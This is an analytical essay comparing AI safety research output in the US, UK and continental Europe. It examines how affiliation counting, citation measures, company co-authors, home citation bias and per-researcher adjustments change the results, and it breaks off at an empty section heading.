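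Assigning authors to their employer's headquarters could reverse the result of the worked example. If paper A's three Zurich authors worked for Google and the database placed them in the United States, full counting would give a tie at 2 to 2. The hubs would lead by 1.8 to 1.2 under fractional counting and by 2 to 1 by first author. Crediting the headquarters makes sense for a study of who controls research, but a study of where safety researchers live and work needs the address printed on the paper.

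An author with two employers can belong to both regions. Suppose one of paper B's Munich authors also has a post at Oxford. Under full counting, paper B becomes a joint paper and the regions tie at 3 to 3, although no one new worked on it. Waltman and van Eck would split that author's half of the credit equally between the two universities, for a score of 1.70 to 1.30.

Strauss and colleagues give each author only one affiliation, choosing an organisation they track where possible. That makes sense for comparing a fixed list of American universities and companies, but not for comparing regions. If a study tracked Oxford but not Munich, the author would count as wholly British, and the Anglophone hubs would move ahead, 1.55 to 1.45.

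Listing one institution under several names mostly affects rankings of institutions. Waltman and van Eck give the example of Leiden University and Leiden University Medical Center, which a study may want to treat as one organisation. The Technical University of Munich has 340 articles in the Almanac, and Microsoft, one place below, has 326. If ETO's software had filed 15 of Munich's articles under another name, the university would rank behind Microsoft. Germany's total would stay the same, because articles under both names would count towards it.

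The number of organisations a researcher lists can affect country totals if a study gives each organisation equal weight. French researchers often work in laboratories run jointly by a university, CNRS and the computer science institute Inria, and may list all three. If a researcher who did so wrote a paper with a colleague at Oxford, France would get three quarters of the credit by organisation but half by author. In Waltman and van Eck's data, France has only 1.3% more papers by organisation (91,878) than by author (90,662).

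Authors who change countries cause errors mainly in studies that assign papers by where people work now. If a researcher wrote five papers in Zurich and then joined Anthropic, ETO would still assign those papers to Switzerland, but a study based on her current profile would assign them to the United States. Such studies would understate the continent's past output if more safety researchers move from the continent to the hubs than the other way.

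If a researcher changes jobs between two versions of a paper, the preprint may list ETH Zurich while the conference version, published eight months later, lists Google DeepMind. ETO combines author data from all versions and then removes duplicates using names, organisations and identifiers, so the merged record could keep both affiliations. Full counting would then credit the paper to both Switzerland and the UK, even if she wrote it alone. A study can avoid this by always taking affiliations from the earliest version, which is probably closest to where she did the work, or by consistently using another version.

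## Weighing papers by citations

Counting papers gives an article that nobody uses the same credit as one that hundreds of researchers build on, so comparisons usually count citations as well. According to ETO, the average American safety article from 2019 to 2024 has 48.1 citations, the average British one 37.8 and the average German one 32.3. The United States therefore leads Germany by 49% in citations per article, and it also publishes more. Most of this citation gap comes from a fairly small number of famous papers, and it shrinks when the same citations are used in another way.

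### Three citation measures

The simplest measure is the one above:

- Mean citations = total citations ÷ number of papers

Weighing papers by citations favours older papers and busy fields. In ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022, the average AI safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16. A department could double its average citations per article by moving from general AI research to safety, without doing better work.

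Normalised scores correct for this by comparing each paper with others like it:

- Normalised score = a paper's citations ÷ the mean citations of papers from the same field and year
- Mean normalised citation score = sum of the normalised scores ÷ number of papers

A score of 1 is average. Suppose a group in Munich has a 2019 paper with 40 citations, where the average for its field and year is 50, and a 2024 paper with 15, where the average is 10. Dividing each paper's citations by its average gives scores of 0.8 and 1.5, so the group's mean is 1.15, or 15% above average. *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes* (2012) also describes an alternative that divides the group's average actual citations by its average expected citations. This gives 27.5 ÷ 30, or 0.92, which is below average. The older paper has more influence on this version because its expected number of citations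 is higher. The Leiden Ranking of universities has used the mean normalised score, according to *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014).

The top-10% rate ignores how far a paper is above the threshold:

- Top-10% rate = 100 × (papers among the most cited tenth of their field and year) ÷ (all papers)

*An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact* (2020) defines the measure in much the same way. ETO applies it by year only and treats AI safety as a single field.

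*A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024) points out that many papers often have the same number of citations, which makes it hard to select exactly the most cited tenth. Comparing papers within a calendar year is also imprecise for recent work, since a paper from January 2024 has had almost a year longer to be cited than one from December. These problems affect individual papers near the threshold more than they affect a country with thousands of articles.

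### How famous papers distort a mean

Citations are very unevenly distributed. *How to analyse percentile impact data meaningfully in bibliometrics* (2012) cites a finding that 9 to 10% of articles typically receive about 44% of the citations in their field. A country's or university's mean therefore depends heavily on whether it has a few of these articles. In the Leiden Ranking for 2011/2012, the University of Göttingen came second on mean normalised citations largely because of one extremely highly cited publication. Normalising for field and year doesn't prevent this, and *Remaining problems with the "New Crown Indicator" (MNCS) of the CWTS* (2010) suggests using the median of the normalised scores rather than the mean.

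The OpenAI paper on following instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, shows how much one paper can raise a country's mean. If one of its authors had been in Munich, Germany's mean citations per paper would be 37.3 instead of 32.3, almost level with the UK's. Germany's top-10% rate would be 10.24% instead of 10.20%.

*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studied about 70,000 papers in the neighbouring field of natural language processing and counted how often they cited one another. Among the ten countries that produced the most papers, the United States, the UK and Canada had the highest mean citations, and by 2021 the gap between the highest and lowest mean was 15.11 citations. The medians were much closer, at 6 for the United States and 3 for India, but the United States had many more of the very highly cited papers.

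### Top-10% rates in the Almanac

The Almanac doesn't publish top-10% rates, but ETO gives the number of top-cited articles for ten countries and their mean citations. That is enough to calculate the rates and also the mean for each country's remaining articles:

| Country | Mean citations, all articles | Top-cited articles | Top-10% rate | Mean citations, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% | 17.9 |
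| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% | 15.9 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% | 14.7 |
| France | 32.0 | at most 99 | at most 8.5% | unknown |
| Italy | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% | 14.2 |
| China | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% | 14.2 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% | 15.6 |
| Australia | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% | 17.6 |

(France isn't among the ten countries with the most top-cited articles, so it can't have more than the 99 of South Korea, in tenth place.)

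About 14% of American safety articles are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 13% of British and 10% of German ones. The American lead over Germany is 36% on this measure and 49% on mean citations. Germany would need 95 more top-cited articles to match the American rate, or 64 more to match the British one. These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Treating the articles as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points on the 3.7-point gap with the United States and 1.8 points on the 2.5-point gap with the UK.

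Articles in the most-cited tenth account for 86% of the difference between the American and German mean citation counts. The United States has proportionally more of these articles, and they average 235 citations each, compared with 187 for the German ones. The British and German averages in this group are nearly the same, so the UK leads Germany mainly because it has more of these articles. Outside the top tenth, the three countries are fairly close.

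Germany's rate is about the world average, which is 10% by definition. But this is a low standard, because articles from smaller producers, or with no recorded country, bring the average down. The eight countries with both numbers available (those in the table except France, plus India) have a combined rate of 12.7%, while the remaining articles have a rate of roughly 6%.

Weighting by citations also widens the regional gap. The Anglophone hubs have 1,956 top-cited articles, while Germany, France and Italy have at most 463. The hubs therefore lead by at least 4.2 to 1, compared with 3.0 to 1 for all articles. Both regions' counts include joint papers.

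These three countries might not represent the rest of the continent. Australia has the highest rate in the table, and Singapore's must be at least 17.7%, since it has 165 top-cited articles but too few articles overall to be among the ten largest producers. Small countries with many foreign co-authors can do well on this measure because joint papers tend to be highly cited. Switzerland and the Netherlands could have similarly high rates. A country with 600 safety articles could have a rate of 16.5% and still miss the top-cited list.

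The rates have changed less between editions of the Almanac than the shares of articles have. For the older editions, a region's rate is roughly 10% times its share of top-cited articles, divided by its share of all articles. For 2017 to 2022, ETO credited American authors with 58% of top-cited articles and 40% of all articles, which gives a rate of 14.5%. For 2018 to 2023, the shares were 44% and 30%, which gives 14.7%. The American rate barely moved even though the American share of articles fell by a quarter. The rate for Europe, which may include the UK, rose from 7.9% to 9.4%, although rounding could account for some of the increase.

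### Possible reasons for the gap

German output grew faster than American output, so the average German article is newer, but this explains little of the United States' 49% lead in citations per article. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, the average German article would be about 4.0 years old in 2026 and the average American one 4.2. If citations also build up in proportion to age, that difference would give the United States a lead of about 5%. Australian output grew even faster than German output, yet Australia has the highest mean citations per article. Age shouldn't affect the top-10% rates much, because they compare articles from the same year.

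Current citation counts could also understate the eventual gap, because many safety papers in the Almanac are only a few years old. Among the language-processing papers that Rungta and colleagues studied, the difference in mean citations between the most and least cited of the ten leading countries was about 3.5 in the first two years after publication, but about 23 after 15 years.

Germany may publish more in subjects that attract fewer citations. The Almanac's figures can't rule this out, but the two countries' subject mixes would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap. For example, safety might consist of a popular subfield, where 15% of papers reach the top tenth, and a less popular one, where 7% do. If both countries did equally well within each subfield, 86% of American papers and 40% of German papers would have to be in the popular one to produce rates of 13.9% and 10.2%.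 In language processing, Rungta and colleagues found that geographic gaps persisted after they controlled for subfield and place of publication. Subject mix probably explains some, but not all, of Germany's lower rate.

**Company co-authors.** This matters much more. Google's 363 articles average 199.5 citations and Microsoft's 326 average 99.7. Six American companies (these two, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia) have 11% of American safety articles but 25% of the citations. Removing the companies' articles from both countries changes the means as follows:

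- United States without the six companies: 427,900 citations ÷ 10,498 articles = 40.8
- Germany without Bosch: 78,000 citations ÷ 2,495 articles = 31.3

The gap falls about 40%, from 15.8 citations per article to 9.5. This slightly overstates the effect of companies, because an article by two companies is subtracted twice. On the top-10% measure, removing only the articles by Google and Microsoft, the two companies whose top-cited totals are available, lowers the American rate from 13.9% to 12.9%.

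Whether to remove the companies depends on the question. They are part of the American research system, and Germany has nothing comparable to Google. But much of the difference in mean citations comes from companies, which matters when comparing German and American universities.

**Citing compatriots.** Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than you would expect by chance. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) found a significant preference for domestic work in 71 countries, including the 49 most productive. This preference can benefit larger countries more because their researchers have more compatriots to cite them.

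A high share of domestic citations doesn't prove bias, since a country that publishes a lot of papers would receive many domestic citations even if people chose references at random. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, separated the two effects using about 45 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They started with two measures:

- Home reference rate = references to papers from the same country ÷ references whose country is known
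- Home citation rate = citations from papers from the same country ÷ citations whose country is known

They then shuffled the links between papers ten times, randomizing who cited whom while preserving the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations. Dividing the real rate of domestic citation by the shuffled rate gives the bias. If 30% of a country's references are domestic and the shuffled network gives 20%, its researchers cite compatriots 1.5 times as often as chance would predict.

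All five countries in the study had ratios above 1. American, British, German and Indian authors' preference for domestic references stayed about the same over time, while Chinese authors' preference fell. More than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, but Deng and colleagues attribute much of this to the number of papers China publishes. Their random network ignores subject, so part of the remaining apparent bias may come from specialists citing the best work in a field their country leads. Deng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the pattern remained after self-citations were removed, so self-citation can't be the whole explanation.

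How much could this contribute to the American lead in safety? *On the relation between the degree of internationalization of cited and citing* (2021) reports an earlier finding that an average European paper is 39% more likely to cite a European paper than a random American one. As a rough estimate, a preference of that size raises a country's citations as follows:

Increase from home preference = 0.39 × the country's share of all citing papers

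With the Almanac's shares of safety articles, this gives 8% for the United States (0.39 × 21%) and 2% for Germany (0.39 × 5%). The United States would then gain about 6% relative to Germany. Even if Americans wrote 40% of the citing papers, the gain would be 13%. Home preference alone explains a small part of a 49% lead.

Incentives can strengthen researchers' tendency to over-cite compatriots. Deng and colleagues cite studies that linked an abnormal rise in domestic citations in Italy to national policies centred on citation metrics. Such policies would tend to inflate Italy's figures. But *The negative effects of citing with a national orientation* (2018) cites evidence from six scientific fields that the tendency weakened between 1980 and 2010.

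A preference for American and British work among researchers in other countries could matter more. In language processing, Rungta and colleagues found that each of the ten leading countries cited itself most, but all of them also cited the United States, the UK, Germany and Canada heavily, so Germany benefits too.

A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared the similarity of the texts of nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012 with the citations they received. Papers from countries such as the United States, the UK and China had more citations than papers on similar subjects from other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Citation bias ‘unfairly rewards’ US and UK science* (2022). Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* reports that by the 2000s Chinese work in computational sciences had overtaken that of western European countries in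 citations.

This is the most plausible way for bias to disadvantage Germany, but it is hard to know how much of the gap in safety research it explains. The data end before most safety research began. Papers with similar wording can also differ in quality. Two papers may describe the same kind of defence against malicious inputs in almost the same terms, even if only one of the two defences works.

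### Carnegie Mellon and Munich

The gap between universities looks much larger than the gap between countries. Carnegie Mellon's safety articles average 90.3 citations, and those of the Technical University of Munich average 27.5. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Carnegie Mellon's research is more than three times as influential.

126 of Carnegie Mellon's 646 articles are in the top-cited group. They average 365.7 citations each and account for 79% of the university's citations. The other 520 average 23.6, less than the average for all of Munich's articles. Two more papers as highly cited as OpenAI's would raise Munich's mean to about 103, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's.

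Carnegie Mellon's top-10% rate is 19.5%. ETO doesn't list how many of Munich's 340 articles are top-cited. If Munich's top-cited and other articles average as many citations as Germany's, about 25 must be top-cited to give its mean of 27.5 citations, which makes its rate about 7%. Carnegie Mellon's rate would still be 2.6 times as high, so one or two heavily cited papers don't explain the whole difference.

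The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Tsinghua has a higher top-10% rate than Carnegie Mellon (24.7%) but a much lower mean (56.5). A university might prefer Tsinghua's record if it wanted to produce many good papers, or Carnegie Mellon's if it cared most about a few very influential ones.

Carnegie Mellon may do better or more original research, work on more popular subjects, publish more often with American companies, or benefit from its reputation. Being German can't fully explain the difference, because Bosch's articles average 59.6 citations, about the same as Amazon's (59.0) and Nvidia's (61.2).

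### American companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared companies and universities more directly. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

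A keyword filter first removed around half of the collection, keeping only papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of about two dozen words such as "safety", "bias" or "robustness". An OpenAI language model then removed around two thirds of the rest and put each remaining paper in one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, interpretability, and ethics and bias. This definition of AI safety is fairly broad, and the testing category includes ordinary measurements of a model's performance.

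Strauss and colleagues took most of their citation counts from Google Scholar. They divided each paper's citations among its authors in the same way they divided the paper itself, so a laboratory doesn't get full credit for a highly cited paper written mostly by outsiders.

Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead came mainly from alignment and testing. Universities received many more of the citations in ethics and bias.

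Mean citations are available for the organisations' generative AI research as a whole:

| Organisation | Mean citations per paper |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 |
| Meta | 196 |
| Anthropic | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 |
| Microsoft | 32 |
| University of Washington | 30 |
| Stanford | 24 |
| Berkeley | 23 |
| MIT | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 |
| New York University | 17 |

These are means, so a few famous papers could account for much of the gap. But Strauss and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for subject, the odds of being among the most cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high for company papers as for university papers. Microsoft's mean is close to the University of Washington's, so working at a large company isn't enough on its own to attract more citations.

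Some of the companies' citations may come from the fame of their products. Researchers who use a GPT model often cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not they learned anything about safety from it. Strauss and colleagues note that citation totals don't account for originality, and that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later apply.

The study includes no continental European university, so it can't show whether Munich or ETH Zurich would rank above or below the American universities. It also credits papers to organisations rather than places, so work from London or Zurich counts towards Google DeepMind's total along with work from California. The study does support the Almanac's finding that companies, more than universities, account for some of the most highly cited American safety research.

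### Citations as a sign of quality

The case for using citations is that they combine the judgments of many people who know the subject. Peer reviewers judge a paper before anyone has tried to build on it, but citations accumulate as researchers test, extend and compare its results. A useful method will usually be cited more than a useless one. Over thousands of papers, some of the randomness in what researchers choose to cite should also cancel out.

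However, the errors that favour well-known places won't cancel out. Rungta and colleagues point out that papers from rich universities and laboratories tend to get more attention early on, and that papers with more early citations are likely to gain more later. An equally good paper from a less famous institution could fall further behind in citations every year. A company with a popular product, a large audience and many former students at other laboratories has the same advantages.

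A citation doesn't show what the citing researcher thought of the paper. One safety researcher might cite a defence because it works and another because she has broken it, and both citations count the same. Papers that introduce a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can receive thousands of citations from researchers who only used the test.

Some measures try to capture more of how researchers use a paper. One that Deng and colleagues use looks at a paper and one of its references, and checks which of the two later papers cite:

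(papers citing only the new paper − papers citing both) ÷ papers citing either

The score is close to 1 if later researchers cite the new paper without its source, and negative if they mostly cite the two together. If 60 papers cite only the new one, 30 cite both and 10 cite only the source, the score is (60 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.3. Averaging the scores over all of a paper's references shows how far it broke with earlier work, which a citation total doesn't show. Deng and colleagues applied this method to science as a whole, not to AI safety. A high score also wouldn't prove that a paper's results were correct.

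Expert assessment would test quality better than citations do, but it is expensive. In a small study, safety researchers could read 50 German and 50 American papers from the same years and subjects, with names and affiliations removed, and rate their reliability and usefulness. If the German papers scored as well as the American ones despite having fewer citations, reputation and visibility would more likely explain the gap. Until then, Germany's lower top-10% rate is good evidence that its safety papers get less attention than American and British ones, but only weak evidence that they are worse.

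## Adjusting for the number of researchers

The United States has about four times as many people as Germany, so it would be odd if it didn't publish more about AI safety. Dividing each country's articles by its number of people or researchers allows for this. The right number to divide by depends on the question:

| Divide the papers by | Question |
|---|---|
| Population | How much safety research does a country produce for its size? |
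| All researchers | How much does it produce for the size of its scientific workforce? |
| AI researchers | How much do people with the relevant skills publish on safety? |
| Dedicated safety researchers | How much does someone who works on safety full time publish? |
| Distinct authors in the collection | How many papers are there for each person who has published at least one? |

The article counts below are the Almanac's totals for 2019 to 2024, but most of the headcounts come from a single year. A country whose workforce grew quickly over the period will therefore look a little less productive than it was.

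### Population and all researchers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, gives the number of AI authors and inventors in each country, both in total and per 100,000 people. Dividing the total by the per-capita rate gives the population it used for each country, such as 340.1 million for the United States and 83.5 million for Germany.

The number of researchers comes from *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, in which Germany's research ministry (BMFTR) reproduces OECD data from September 2025. According to Figure.NZ's *Number of researchers in OECD countries*, the OECD defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manage projects to do so. The count therefore includes chemists and historians as well as computer scientists. The figures are full-time equivalents, so a person who spends 40% of their time on research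 counts as 0.4, as DBnomics' *Total researchers by sectors of performance* explains.

| Country | Safety articles per million people | Researchers, 2022 | Safety articles per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35.7 | no figure | unknown |
| United States | 34.8 | 1,681,676 | 7.0 |
| Germany | 31.0 | 486,011 | 5.3 |
| Italy | 17.8 | not listed | unknown |
| France | 16.9 | not listed | unknown |

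Adjusting for population changes the ranking. Germany has 5% more safety articles than the UK but 13% fewer per person. The United States has 4.6 times as many as Germany in total but 1.1 times as many per person, which puts it level with the UK.

The regional gap also narrows. The Anglophone hubs have 34.9 safety articles per million people, while Germany, France and Italy together have 22.7, so the ratio between them falls from 3.0 to 1.5. France and Italy account for most of the remaining gap.

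These figures use full counting, which favours countries with many foreign co-authors. If safety papers followed the pattern in science as a whole, fractional counting would put British output per person 8 to 17% below the American level. The hubs would lead the three continental countries by about 1.8 to 1.

Dividing the articles by the number of all researchers increases the American lead over Germany again, to 32%, because Germany has more researchers per thousand people (5.8, compared with 4.9 in the United States). Averaging the numbers of researchers for 2019 to 2022 gives almost the same result. But many of these researchers work for companies and rarely publish. Dividing the articles only by research staff in higher education, including technicians, gives an American lead of 45%. That probably exaggerates the difference between universities, since many of the American articles come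 from companies.

The UK has no official count of researchers because it has revised its estimates of research staff in business to allow for companies its surveys had missed, and the OECD hadn't yet added the new numbers. The UK's rate still likely falls within a fairly narrow range. If the UK had as many researchers per person as Germany, it would have 6.1 safety articles per 1,000 researchers, between Germany and the United States. With the American ratio, it would have 7.2, slightly ahead of the United States.

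France would match Germany only if it had about 218,000 researchers or fewer. If it had as many researchers per person as Germany, it would have nearly 400,000, so France is very likely behind on this measure too.

### AI researchers

Most scientists couldn't write an AI safety paper, so AI researchers seem a better group to divide by. Stanford HAI's figures come from a company called Zeki, which identifies "top AI authors and inventors" outside China from their papers, datasets and models. The counts are for 2025:

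| Country | AI authors and inventors | Safety articles per 1,000 of them | Share with a PhD | Safety articles per 1,000 with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 54 | 42% | 128 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 53 | 26% | 206 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 72 | 51% | 141 |
| France | 18,820 | 62 | 41% | 151 |
| Italy | 13,230 | 79 | 34% | 233 |

On this measure the hubs lose their lead altogether. They have 56 safety articles per 1,000 AI authors and inventors, and Germany, France and Italy have 60. Counting only people with a PhD moves Germany from last place to second, because only about a quarter of the Germans on the list have one. (Almost another quarter of the Germans are in the "other" category for education, which may include some PhDs.)

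It would be a mistake to conclude that Italian AI researchers are especially productive. The number of safety articles per AI researcher is the product of two things:

Safety articles per AI researcher = safety's share of AI articles × AI articles per AI researcher

Only the first relates to safety. The UK is ahead of Germany in this table because it has 2.2 AI articles of any kind for each person on Zeki's list, while Germany has 1.4. The United States has 1.2, Italy has 3.2 and Japan has 9.1. Japanese researchers surely don't publish almost eight times as much as American ones. Zeki's list must cover a much smaller share of the AI workforce in some countries than in others, which could also explain Italy's position.

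Other counts of AI workers give different results. *Talent in, talent out*, a report from the Berlin think tank interface, puts Germany and the Netherlands first in the EU for concentration of AI researchers and engineers. In Zeki's data, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark are ahead of Germany per person. CSET has a more precise definition of the AI development workforce, covering people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, but applies it only to the United States. Many of those people build products and have no reason to publish, so the number of papers per worker would reveal little about research.

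**Switzerland.** It may have the strongest claim of any continental country on a per-head basis. It has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the highest rate in Stanford HAI's figures, compared with 65 in the United States. But it isn't among the Almanac's ten largest producers of safety research, so it could have any number of safety articles up to 931. To match the American rate, it would need:

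- about 315 articles, relative to population
- about 370, relative to all researchers (using 2021, since there is no Swiss figure for 2022)
- about 535, relative to AI authors and inventors

If Switzerland had 450 articles, for instance, it would be ahead of the United States on the first two measures and behind on the third. Small countries can have high rates per person. Singapore has 6 million people and 165 safety articles among the most cited tenth, or 27 per million people, compared with 4.8 per million in the United States.

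Free data could fill this gap. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* has downloadable tables of AI articles by country and year, with the years that are still incomplete marked. Combining these tables with a Swiss count from the safety labels for OpenAlex would show how much of Switzerland's AI research is about safety.

### The specialisation index

Safety's share of a country's AI research avoids the problem of counting people. Bibliometricians often compare such shares with the world average, using a specialisation index:

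Specialisation index = (country's safety articles ÷ country's AI articles) ÷ (world's safety articles ÷ world's AI articles)

An index of 1 means that a country gives safety the same weight as the world as a whole. An index of 2 means that it gives safety twice that weight.

The Almanac's rounded shares imply about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide for 2019 to 2024, of which about 56,300, or 3.1%, are about safety. In Germany, 3.88% of AI articles are about safety, so its index is 3.88 ÷ 3.06, or 1.27. The last two columns below estimate safety's share of AI articles at each end of the period, assuming that both kinds of article grew at a steady rate:

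| Country | Specialisation index, 2019–2024 | Safety share, 2019 | Safety share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.48 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany | 1.27 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.05 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| France | 0.94 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Italy | 0.81 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| China | 0.48 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Germany is clearly more specialised in safety than the UK. The UK and France are both close to the world average, and rounding in the Almanac's shares could move every index by about 4%. By 2024, Germany may have been giving safety almost as much weight as the United States did, and France as much as the UK did.

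The hubs' combined index is 1.38, and that of Germany, France and Italy is 1.05, so safety's share of AI research is about 30% higher in the hubs. The hubs have 3.0 times as many safety articles as the three continental countries, mostly because their AI research overall is about 2.3 times as large.

Older figures gave the United States a much higher index. Semafor reported that 5% of 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers and 2% of AI research overall. That gives an index of 2.5 for the United States and 0.5 for China. These indexes aren't very reliable, because the 2% they are divided by is small and rounded. ETO's approximate totals for 2017 to 2022 are 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles. That makes the overall share 2.5%, which lowers the American index to 2.0.

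The index can also be calculated from a country's share of the world's safety articles divided by its share of the world's AI articles. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, American authors have 18% of AI articles for 2017 to 2022, Chinese authors 25% and European authors 17%. Their shares of safety articles for the same years were 40%, 12% and 19%. This gives:

- United States: 40 ÷ 18 = 2.2
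- Europe: 19 ÷ 17 = 1.1
- China: 12 ÷ 25 = 0.5

China's index has hardly changed since then, and the American one has dropped by about a third. Some of the drop may be real, since safety research grew more slowly in the United States than in the other countries in the table. But ETO also changed how it matches authors to organisations, so the old and new American figures aren't comparable.

No current index covers Europe as a whole. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives regional totals for AI, but these are sums of country counts, so they include some joint articles more than once. Dividing a deduplicated count of European safety articles by this inflated total would make Europe look less specialised than it is.

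Missing affiliations also make every country's index too low if safety papers lack them more often than other AI papers do, which seems likely. The Almanac's top ten safety producers, excluding Australia, whose AI total is unknown, have a combined safety share of 2.5%. Using that as the baseline instead of the world average of 3.1% raises France's index from 0.94, slightly below average, to 1.16. The order of the countries stays the same because every index changes by the same proportion.

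A high index also doesn't mean that a country's researchers are productive, and the index can rise simply because other AI research stagnates. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew faster in Italy (176%) than in France (109%). Yet safety's share of AI research grew faster in France, because France's total AI research grew by only 11%, while Italy's grew by 70%.

### Papers per distinct author

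Dividing papers by the people who wrote them at least uses the same collection for both numbers. Shrestha and colleagues counted both for their 692 papers on AI bias:

| Country | Papers ÷ distinct authors | First-author papers ÷ distinct first authors |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 27 ÷ 52 = 0.52 | 18 ÷ 15 = 1.20 |
| United Kingdom | 79 ÷ 183 = 0.43 | 47 ÷ 43 = 1.09 |
| Germany | 60 ÷ 148 = 0.41 | 39 ÷ 37 = 1.05 |
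| India | 25 ÷ 64 = 0.39 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 |
| United States | 389 ÷ 1,145 = 0.34 | 337 ÷ 304 = 1.11 |
| China | 60 ÷ 241 = 0.25 | 51 ÷ 49 = 1.04 |

The UK leads the United States by 27% on the first measure, but the United States is slightly ahead on the second, where the differences between countries are small. Since a paper has only one first author, the second measure removes the effect of team size, which seems to cause most of the spread in the first.

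The reason is arithmetical. If you count every appearance of a British name on a paper, the total is the number of British authors multiplied by the average number of papers each wrote. It is also the number of papers multiplied by the average number of British authors on each. So:

Papers ÷ distinct authors = papers per author ÷ domestic authors per paper

Suppose the average researcher in both London and Beijing co-wrote 1.2 of the papers, but each London paper has three authors from the UK and each Beijing paper has five from China. London would score 0.40 and Beijing 0.24, even though the average researcher in each city co-wrote the same number of papers.

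Joint papers distort the ratio further. If six people in Boston write a paper together, the United States scores 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. If three of the six work in London instead, the United States and the UK each score 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, for the same paper. In the bias collection, this benefits the UK much more than the United States, because their 29 joint papers make up 37% of the British total but only 7% of the American one.

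Across the whole collection, Shrestha and colleagues' co-authorship network has 2,502 authors for 692 papers, or 0.28 papers per author. Joint papers raise five of the six countries in the table above that ratio. Fractional counting would remove this inflation, although countries with larger teams would still score lower.

Even the British figure is uncertain. In one place, Shrestha and colleagues give the UK 70 papers, which would lower its ratio to 0.38 and put it behind Germany. They also identified authors by name alone, so two researchers with the same name count as one, which raises their country's ratio.

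### Dedicated safety researchers

The most useful number to divide by would be the number of people who work on AI safety in each country, but only rough global estimates exist. Informal estimates for 2025 are of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research worldwide. People in the field make these estimates by listing known safety organisations and guessing from their staff pages how many people work on safety. This leaves out most university researchers who study safety outside dedicated organisations.

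Estimates for companies are no more precise. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A flight holds a few hundred people, so the suggestion is broadly consistent with the informal estimates, but it doesn't help compare London with Zurich.

Dividing the Almanac's articles by these headcounts gives absurd results. With about 56,300 safety articles and 600 researchers, each researcher would have written 94 articles in six years. Most of the articles are by people who aren't among the 600, such as a robotics professor who writes a paper on robustness every other year.

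The mismatch doesn't only inflate the totals. It can also create a difference between countries that doesn't exist. In this invented example, two countries have the same number of papers and researchers under a broad definition of safety, but Country B has more dedicated specialists:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, broad definition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Researchers who write them | 500 | 500 |
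| Papers, narrow definition | 20 | 200 |
| Dedicated researchers who write them | 10 | 100 |
| Broad papers ÷ all their researchers | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow papers ÷ dedicated researchers | 2 | 2 |
| Broad papers ÷ dedicated researchers | 100 | 10 |

Researchers in both countries are equally productive when output and headcount use the same definition, whether broad or narrow. Dividing the broad output count by the narrow headcount makes Country A look ten times as productive, only because it has fewer specialists. This mismatch could easily distort a comparison of Germany with the UK, which has far more dedicated organisations.

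Using a narrow count of papers helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The count of three machine learning conferences used a narrow definition, and of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve, only 150 had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. If researchers outside these organisations also write most of the European papers that meet the narrow definition, the headcount has to include them, and someone has to decide how much of their time goes to safety.

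So we can't yet say whether a full-time safety researcher in Munich or Zurich publishes more or less than one in London or Berkeley. OpenAlex data could show how many people in each country have written, say, two safety papers in three years. That would be a reasonable estimate of the number of active authors, but using it to measure productivity would be circular, because it counts only people who have already published.

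A fairer test would choose the researchers before counting their papers. It could take everyone who belonged to a set of safety groups in January 2023, record how much of their time they spent on safety, and count their papers over the next three years, keeping researchers who published none in the sample. Fractional counting would keep large teams and foreign co-authors from inflating the totals. The main difficulty would be finding the continental groups, since a robotics laboratory in Munich might have three people working on safety but not mention safety on its staff page.

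## Testing whether frontier laboratories use European research

A group in Munich could publish more papers per researcher than any group in Berkeley, and collect more citations, without influencing anything OpenAI or Anthropic does. Finding out whether frontier laboratories use research from continental Europe requires reading their publications to see which outside work they cite and why. These citations are public, but most are weak evidence that a laboratory used the work.

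### Four kinds of evidence

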